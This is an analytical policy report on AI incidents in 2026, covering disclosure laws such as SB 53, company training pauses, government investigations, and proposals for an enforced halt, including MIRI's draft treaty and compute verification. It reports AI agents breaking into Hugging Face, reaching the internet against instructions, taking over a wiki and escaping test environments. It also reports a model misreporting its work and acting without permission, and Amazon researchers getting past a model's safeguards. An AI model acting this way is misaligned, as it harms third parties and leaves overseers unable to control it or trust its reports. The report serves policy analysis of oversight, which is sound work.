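The shortest delay on OpenAI's side after July is for the newest case. The company may have become faster, but the list would show this pattern even if it hadn't, because a list published in mid-October can include an October case only if someone found it quickly. October cases that take three months to find will not appear until 2027.

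### Narrow laws, or companies that do not notice?

Many critics of SB 53 think the problem is how the law was drafted. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws would not cover these events and that expanding them would be a more durable solution than voluntary disclosure. State Senator Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the Hugging Face attack.

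Arnold and Llerena propose detailed fixes to the rules. Companies would have to report stolen models and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt. They would also report surprising events that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. The rules would cover models that a company has not released, which are often its most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. An agency would have the power to investigate and to adjust the categories as it learned more. To limit the burden, a company could send a brief notice first and a full report once it had dealt with the emergency.

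Suppose such a rule had been in force in May and had covered an agent that reached the internet against its developer's instructions. If California's 15-day deadline had run from when OpenAI staff noticed, a report would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who read it could at least have asked whether the agents could still reach the internet. The short summary that the law now requires might not have prompted that question, so the content of reports matters as well as the threshold for filing them.

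A lower threshold also has a drawback, because the emergency office could receive hundreds of reports about minor test failures and miss a serious one among them. Arnold and Llerena think a broad duty to report is reasonable as long as each report is brief and only the worst events trigger more burdensome requirements. That seems right for the known cases, since 19 reports in ten months would not overwhelm a state agency. Handling the reports would be harder if agents misbehaved thousands of times a day.

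The other explanation is that disclosure can only cover what companies notice and decide to share. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Outside researchers exposed the wiki case, and Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI had announced one. In mid-October, OpenAI published four cases from June, three of which it had not learned of until August or September. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which relies mostly on public reports, cannot rule out much more severe events that companies did not disclose or did not notice.

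The cryptocurrency payment shows why the two explanations call for different remedies. It happened on June 26, OpenAI discovered it in September, and the public learned of it in mid-October, so between 60 and 90 percent of the delay came before discovery. A law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would have shortened only the delay after discovery. A company that used all 15 days would have reported between mid-September and mid-October.

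If a company has to report a break-in only after discovering it, the rule could reward the company for not looking. Arnold and Llerena see the same problem with risk assessments. If a company must report what its assessments find but no rule sets a minimum standard for them, the easiest way to have nothing to report is to assess less. Likewise, a company that monitors less will have fewer break-ins to report, so a law meant to catch break-ins has to require companies to look for them.

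In August OpenAI asked California for a rule of this kind. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, now wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and evaluate their models. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that the cost of complying could protect established developers from smaller rivals. That would depend on who had to comply, and legislators could limit the rule to larger developers by keeping SB 53's revenue threshold.

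METR wants investigations to also examine how a model came to misbehave. Investigators would search training data to see how often similar behavior had occurred, and run experiments that remove parts of the data to see what changes (The Decoder). The Hugging Face investigation excluded this question, which matters because training may reward misconduct that no one has spotted. Forlini reports that when the unreleased model took the hospital data, the automated grader did not consistently flag this and marked some of the responses correct.

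Both explanations are partly right. Narrow drafting explains why OpenAI could know about the wiki for weeks without a clear duty to tell anyone, and legislators can fix that fairly easily. It does not explain why the company took so long to notice many of the other cases. A monitoring requirement would help only to the extent that monitors catch misconduct. OpenAI had not run its monitors on the tests that led to the attack, and it calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it improved that system using what it had learned from the attack, so the result shows little about how the system would handle an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. Newer models may also be harder to monitor. Fortune reports that OpenAI's evaluations found a substantial decline in how much its newer Astra model's written reasoning can reveal about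 potential misbehavior.

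## What did companies and governments do once the danger was disclosed?

Pause advocates claim that disclosure puts a danger on record but doesn't stop it. In the months after July 2026, OpenAI twice paused some of its training and canceled the release of one model, and officials in California, Washington and Brussels began or planned investigations. But OpenAI released two more powerful models by the end of November, and none of the investigations had stopped anything by early December.

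Timing alone does not show that disclosure caused these responses. A company whose agents have attacked someone knows about the danger even if it doesn't tell the public, and it might pause for its own reasons. Disclosure made a difference only if people outside the company learned something from it and then acted, or pushed the company to act.

### From the July disclosure to the August pause

Companies were already worried before the public heard about the attack on Hugging Face. On June 4, Anthropic proposed that leading developers work out a coordinated way to pause, arguing that "it would be good for the world to have the option" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On July 20, the day before it disclosed its role in the attack, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The paper described how the company had suspended internal access to a model built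 for long tasks because the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI was responding to its own observations rather than to outside pressure.

The July 21 disclosure most clearly affected a rival, Anthropic. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the disclosure led Anthropic to find three break-ins by its own models, after which the company paused training in late July and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. Without the disclosure, Anthropic might have kept testing with the same fault.

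On July 28, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). A day later, more than 1,200 people had signed, including Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026).

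The letter's signatories asked only for the means to slow down if that became necessary, though later reports sometimes called it a demand for a slowdown. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) linked the letter to the hacking scandal of the previous week. The scandal probably drew signatures, but Anthropic's June proposal shows the idea was older.

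After the attack, OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored limited code execution, then decided for each kind of work whether it could safely resume. On August 18, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

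OpenAI gave two reasons for the pause: the Hugging Face attack, and its August 7 finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI would have known about both even if it had published neither. Publicity may still have made the pause longer or the safeguards stricter, but the company's account doesn't show that it did.

The pause was also narrow. OpenAI stressed in a newsletter, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, that customers kept their products and research continued. The accompanying safeguards were more durable. OpenAI began monitoring all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covers. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot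 establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

Anthropic did not join in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require such a pause. The article said of both companies that "neither is stopping".

### A request to California, and a new model

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor only for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face but would not clearly cover the agents' takeover of the German wiki.

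The Next Web collected skeptical reactions. A Business Insider journalist suggested that OpenAI was advertising how good its models were at hacking while taking credit for restraint. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that some companies now asking for rules had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year before. Self-interest does not make the proposal bad, but OpenAI made it in the last days of the legislative session, when it was doubtful that legislators could still act. In the second week of September, after the session had ended, Mission Local still described SB 53's reporting duty in its original form and mentioned no amendment. The proposal therefore seems to have failed, at least for 2026.

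In early August, OpenAI said it would eventually release Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the August 7 finding. A limited set of organizations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

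By then OpenAI had isolated its development systems more strictly and added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it, as its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra explains. It had also caught up commercially. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's best model, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative.

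### September's calls and second pause

New pressure came from inside the industry. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026, Associated Press). Four days later, NPR reported that the heads of both companies had called for AI development to slow down (Huo, 2026). OpenAI would also delay its sale of shares to the public. According to the International Bar Association, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that the pace of development needed to slow, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would welcome safety requirements for leading laboratories.

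By then the public also knew about the German wiki and had the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack, so disclosure probably contributed to the executives' call. But the call was not binding, and the Trump administration had already rejected a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury as replying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

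On September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Work resumed on October 1, according to the company's November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. An OpenAI agent had also reached the internet in May, but training continued even though staff had noticed. The September response was much stronger, which suggests that OpenAI had learned from the summer. But the event also shows that the August safeguards had not fully worked, since one of their main purposes was to keep models off the internet.

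Product launches continued during the September pause. The change log in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card lists two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on September 22, and the company's always-on agents, called Dots, on September 29.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to proceed without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. This account comes from a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release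 of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

No official ordered OpenAI to shelve the model. Internal tests found the faults, so disclosure could have contributed only indirectly, by making another public failure more damaging. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because customers do not want an agent that misreports its work. It said it would focus on making future models safer, and it expected them to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, five to nine weeks after canceling GPT-6.1.

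### Investigations

Governments moved more slowly. By early September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 may give him little to enforce, because the state's emergency office had said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. He could still examine whether OpenAI had followed its published safety framework. Members of Congress also demanded records from OpenAI, "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

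The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can compel companies to answer its questions. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an inquiry begun that summer, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. Published safety promises could help the agency because it can compare them with what the companies did.

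Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission very likely became interested because both had disclosed break-ins by their agents. Of the investigating bodies, it has the clearest power to restrict a model, but it had not yet used that power four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement.

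### The government's order to withdraw two models

The US government has forced a company to withdraw a model only once, before the Hugging Face attack and for a different reason. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners working on computer security. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

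The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the method could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. But Anthropic called the technique minor and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

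That result is evidence that the danger was not unique to Fable, although it comes from the company under restriction. Anthropic also said that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", according to LBC. This may be true if the standard required safeguards that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic considers probably impossible.

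No transparency rule appears to have played a part. SB 53 does not require a business partner to report a weakness in another company's model, and the voluntary federal framework for early access, which President Trump had ordered on June 2, did not exist yet. The government acted on a private report, using a law meant to control exports. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce most likely relied on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and on a type of letter that imposes a license requirement immediately. He calls the theory plausible for the model's weights but much less certain for people who only use the model remotely. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog also describes export law as a strained fit.

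The government's motives are also in doubt. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that officials were punishing the company and weren't seriously worried about the model. But on June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which makes it less likely that the government acted only to punish Anthropic. OpenAI got permission for a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

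Commerce lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable was available again the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also rejected more harmless requests. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity in exchange for the lifting of controls.

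Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported in October that the government had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. A review before release also misses dangers inside a company. Three days after the government cleared GPT-5.6 for public release, agents that included a version of the same model began breaking into Hugging Face during an internal test.

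The episode also shows a drawback of letting officials order a halt based on what companies disclose. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may share less if information they volunteer can trigger a ban, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on voluntary information. Mandatory reports and independent inspections would reduce this problem, because companies would have less choice about what officials learn.

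### Did disclosure lead to restraint?

| Action in 2026 | Who ordered it | What it stopped | How long | Did disclosure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Commerce Department | All access to both models | 19 days for Fable; some US organizations regained Mythos from June 26 | No, a private report did |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6, June 26 | OpenAI, at the government's request | General release | 12 days | No |
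| Anthropic's pause, late July | Anthropic | Training | Unclear | Probably |
| OpenAI's first pause, announced August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest run stayed on hold longer | Perhaps in part |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 20 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | At most indirectly |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | OpenAI | One release | Permanent, but a successor followed in November | At most indirectly |
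| Employee letter, SB 53 request and chief executives' call, July to September | Nobody | Nothing | Not applicable | Probably in part |
| California and FTC investigations; planned EU investigations | Each authority | Nothing by early December | Unfinished or not yet open | Probably |

Supporters of transparency can point to how quickly companies responded. Within four weeks of OpenAI's announcement, two of the leading developers had paused training, and more than a thousand of the industry's employees had asked for a way to slow it down. If a pause is meant to allow repairs to a test environment, it can reasonably end once the repairs are finished, so a short pause is not necessarily a weak one. Some changes also outlasted the pauses. OpenAI said in its November statement that its frontier training no longer has live internet access, that a central system can stop a job's model output within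 35 seconds of an order, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

Pause advocates can reply that none of this slowed the industry much. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted a total of 25 of the 137 days between its July disclosure and December 5. Even if the company made no progress on those days, it lost only about 18 percent of the period. How much OpenAI's underlying pace changed is unknown, but if it doubled, as METR estimates Anthropic's did, the company would still have progressed about 1.6 times as fast as before (0.82 × 2), despite the pauses.

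Competition also limits voluntary restraint. The Next Web reports that a Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter still wanted government intervention after the August pause. The employee argued that companies behind in the race have less room to slow down, and doubted that xAI would ever do so by choice. OpenAI's behavior partly supports this, since it returned from its August pause with a model it advertised as better than Anthropic's. But it also shelved GPT-6.1 during the same race, so competition did not override every safety concern.

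So disclosure sometimes leads to restraint. Anthropic's July pause is the best example, and there would probably be no investigations if the companies had kept quiet. But no transparency law produced any of the restraint, and by early December no official who learned of the break-ins had used a power to order a stop. Because SB 53 did not clearly require a report, these months are stronger evidence about voluntary disclosure than about what a better reporting law could do.

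The companies also stopped for faults they expected to fix within weeks, and they could bear the losses. Pause advocates are concerned with a harder case, in which nobody knows how to make the next model safe and stopping means giving up the lead for years. In 2026 no company faced that choice, or at least none said it did.

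## What would an internationally enforced halt prohibit?

The most detailed plan for an enforced halt is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. It would forbid large training runs and some AI research and put most of the world's AI chips under inspection, but people could keep using existing AI models. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, covers all fifteen articles. The numbers in the draft are its writers' best guesses, and they expect negotiators to revise them.

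The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every other country. They would be the only members of its Executive Council at first, and perhaps permanently. The council would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. Below the council, a technical body would track chips, coordinate inspections and update the limits. Its director-general could change a limit immediately if waiting would endanger security, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

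### Limits on training

The draft would not regulate training runs below 10^22 FLOP. It would require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and ban runs above 10^24. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Any new training of a model that existed before the treaty would count as post-training.

The ceiling of 10^24 is a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used an estimated 4 × 10^24, so the draft would have forbidden it. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the ceiling. The draft would therefore push training back to a scale that the leading companies had passed by 2023, and they could not legally train replacements for the models they now sell.

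Scher and colleagues set the limit this low to leave a margin for error and for algorithmic progress made before a treaty takes effect. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, as a precedent for a limit below what countries already have.

A developer seeking approval for a run between the two thresholds would have to give the technical body supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing, so a Chinese inspector could block a project at an American university. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, and the technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt projects it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, from the limits, including the ceiling.

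The draft would let people own up to 16 H100-equivalents without inspection. Whether that allowance is safe depends on how fast 16 chips can train a model. Suppose each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about half its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. Together they perform 8 × 10^15, and the time to reach the approval threshold is

10^22 ÷ (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds,

or about two weeks. The ceiling is a hundred times higher, so the same chips would need about four years to reach it. This assumes that the chips run day and night without breaking down, and that the owner neither replaces them with faster ones nor links them to another cluster. Scher and colleagues arrive at half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a determined cheater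 could reach the limits in the shorter times.

| Total FLOP | What the number marks | 16 H100s, 16-bit | 16 H100s, 8-bit | 100,000 H100s, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval needed above this | 2 weeks | 1 week | 3 minutes |
| 10^23 | Limit on post-training | 5 months | 2.5 months | 33 minutes |
| 10^24 | Ceiling on all training | 4 years | 2 years | 5.6 hours |
| 10^26 | SB 53 begins to apply | 400 years | 200 years | 23 days |

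Sixteen chips are far too slow to build a new frontier model, but within a year someone could use them to give a powerful model with public weights two and a half to five times as much post-training as the draft allows. A data center with 100,000 H100s could pass the ceiling within a working day, so a halt would depend on inspectors knowing at all times what large facilities are doing.

### Limits on chips and research

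Governments would have 120 days from the start of the treaty to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, register it and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many, so the rule would reach well beyond large AI companies. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. The chips could keep running existing models, but if inspectors could not establish what a facility's chips were doing, its operator would have to switch them off.

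Chip factories could also keep working under inspection. The council could cap their yearly output to stop a country from stockpiling chips, then leaving the treaty and racing to superintelligence before others could react. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty. Access to this hardware is meant to encourage them to join.

Limits on compute would not stop algorithmic progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into spreading a training run across sites that inspectors do not monitor. It also restricts work on more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical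 body could allow some of this research under monitoring and prohibit the rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, would remain legal.

Restricting research is probably the most intrusive part of the plan, and Scher and colleagues concede that it is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work. Officials could interview these people and track where they work. The nearest American precedent is the "born secret" doctrine, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Constitution permits this. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how the hydrogen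 bomb works, but it dropped the case before it could reach the Court.

The research rules have become more important since Scher and colleagues wrote them. They judged that using the AI of August 2025 would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer, so controlling training was enough. METR has since estimated that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's model development. A halt that began in 2027 would therefore probably have to forbid some uses of models that companies already have, and inspectors would have to distinguish chips used to answer customers' questions from chips used to design better AI.

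### Violations, withdrawal and the end of the halt

A member that suspected another of cheating could send it an inquiry, and the other would have five days to respond. If the council confirmed a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions. Members with credible evidence that any state or group was trying to build superintelligence could also restrict its trade, assets and visas, or appeal to the UN Security Council. In an emergency, or after other means had failed, the draft would allow a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility doing the work. The attacker would have to minimize harm to others, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work had stopped.

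The consensus rule makes this procedure weakest against China and the United States, the two countries most able to build superintelligence, because each could block a finding against itself. If one did, the other would have to tolerate the violation or act alone, possibly by force. The council would afterwards review whether an attack had been necessary and proportionate, but its two members would probably disagree about that too.

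A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year, the coalition could act to ensure that the country did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and the country would have to cooperate.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an established consensus exists that their methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. Political leaders could add conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they plan for one lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Members would review the treaty every three years. Fundamental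 changes would need the council's consensus, so either power could refuse to relax the rules as long as both remained in the treaty.

The staged route to the treaty would begin with shared information and chip tracking, and would forbid very little at first. MIRI's summary also includes an early promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two countries would then open secure channels between senior officials. Limits on training would come later, and other countries would join after that.

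### Other proposals for a halt

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposed looser limits in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. He would also limit running a model to 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. This second cap restricts finished models, whereas MIRI's FLOP thresholds apply only to training.

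The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, signed by tens of thousands of people, sets no numerical threshold. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and, in a passage quoted by Scher and colleagues, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Superintelligence would therefore remain prohibited if the public did not want it, even if every expert considered it safe. MIRI's suggested conditions for lifting a halt are mostly technical and do not include public consent.

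PauseAI would stop the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. This limit allows more compute than MIRI's, because GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but it may be stricter on capability. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a training run at MIRI's ceiling in December 2026 would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023. American and Chinese inspectors could then approve a model that PauseAI would forbid.

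Bills to ban superintelligence exist in the United States and Britain (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Developers would then have to submit their plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors' one-page summary, *The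 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, calls the "corporate death penalty". The summary compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP; unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents; some AI and chip research | A coalition led by the United States and China | No date; possibly after decades |
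| *Keep the Future Human* | Training above 10^27 FLOP; running a model above 10^20 FLOP per second | Governments | No date |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| PauseAI | Training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 | National governments at first, then a global agreement | When developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control |
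| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence; AI with certain "precursor" traits; for a time, development of the most advanced AI | A new US department | Never for superintelligence; the pause ends when safety rules exist |

The bill is the only one of these proposals drafted as national legislation, but an American law could not stop developers in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US-only pause might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them.

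### Defining what is illegal

The bill's definition of superintelligence appears to have changed before the bill was introduced. Sanders and Casar's summary covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The introduced bill, as Cappelletti describes it, requires that the system exceed human cognitive ability. An AI about as good as people at most tasks would be illegal under the summary's wording but might not meet the later definition. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity.

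The ban on "precursor" traits raises a more immediate problem, because the sponsors' own description of today's models implies that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) in the libertarian magazine Reason. One trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Roll Call lists others, including the capacity to deceive people and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release attributes two of the six traits to today's models, saying that they can automate research to build smarter AI and can get around restrictions to hack into computers.

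This criticism is correct on the wording that Reason quotes. The attack on Hugging Face shows that existing models can hack into computers, and METR's assessment suggests that they already speed up AI research considerably. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Under the sponsors' summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the sponsors may want companies to repair existing models and keep them. But a ban on possession would apply before the repairs were finished, and developers may be unable to remove a model's ability to do AI research without making it worse at programming in general. MIRI's draft avoids this difficulty by leaving existing models legal and limiting their further training. Legislators who want to spare existing models could write a similar exemption.

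Casar said in November that he wanted a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress. Reason notes that the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. A narrower bill would need a definition, which would be hard to write because AI already produces much of the code that companies use to build its successors. Legislators would have to decide how much of that work AI may do.

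A ban on building superintelligence is harder to apply than a limit on training compute, which developers can estimate before training starts. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capabilities if anyone could predict them. If a company discovers only after training that its model is superintelligent, prosecuting it may be too late to prevent harm.

A forbidden outcome is also harder to prove in court than a breach of a compute limit. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids. Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and every larger training run carries some unknown risk of producing a forbidden trait. A prosecutor could call almost any such run reckless, and the defense could find experts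 to testify that the danger was remote. Nobody could safely demonstrate to a jury that a system could destroy humanity. A court enforcing a compute limit would need to know only which chips the company used, how fast they ran and for how long. Treaties use numbers for the same reason. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

A compute limit is clearer, but it is only a rough proxy for danger and needs counting rules. MIRI's limit on post-training applies to each run, so a final text would have to specify when several runs count as one. Otherwise a company could give an existing model ten rounds of training, each just under 10^23 FLOP, and add nearly 10^24 in total without breaking the limit.

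MIRI's draft combines the two kinds of definition. It defines superintelligence by its outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, and presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it. Inspectors would therefore only need to prove how many FLOP were used in training. The draft also restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence, but there is no equivalent number for research, and officials would often have to judge whether an idea would do so before anyone had tried it on a large scale.

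## Could a limit on computing power be verified, and how long would it hold?

Inspectors could use existing methods to find large AI data centers and track most new chips. They could not yet prove what the chips are doing without posting people on site or switching the chips off, and they might never find some small hidden clusters. Even a perfectly enforced limit would weaken every year as developers found ways to do more with the same computing power.

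| Task | Tools that exist | Tools still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Find existing chips | Sales records, compulsory registration, satellites, searches | Software updates that make chips report their location |
| Follow new chips | Inspectors at a few factories | Tamper-proof location reporting built into chips |
| Establish what chips are doing | Resident inspectors, cameras, power meters, switching chips off | Chips that report their own work; automated checks that can withstand a hostile government |
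| Detect forbidden research | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying, signed statements | Trustworthy AI review of code; proof of what data a model was trained on |

### Finding and counting chips

Large sites are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They also propose inspecting aluminum smelters, which need comparable amounts of power, to check that none has been converted into a data center.

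Finding smaller clusters would take police work. Officials would compare sales records with what owners had registered, interview cooling technicians and pose as buyers on the black market. The treaty draft's timetable requires them to register sites of 10,000 chips or more on the first day, clusters of 1,000 by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100 and clusters of 16 only in the second year. This seems to conflict with the draft's rule that countries must declare every cluster above 16 chips within 120 days.

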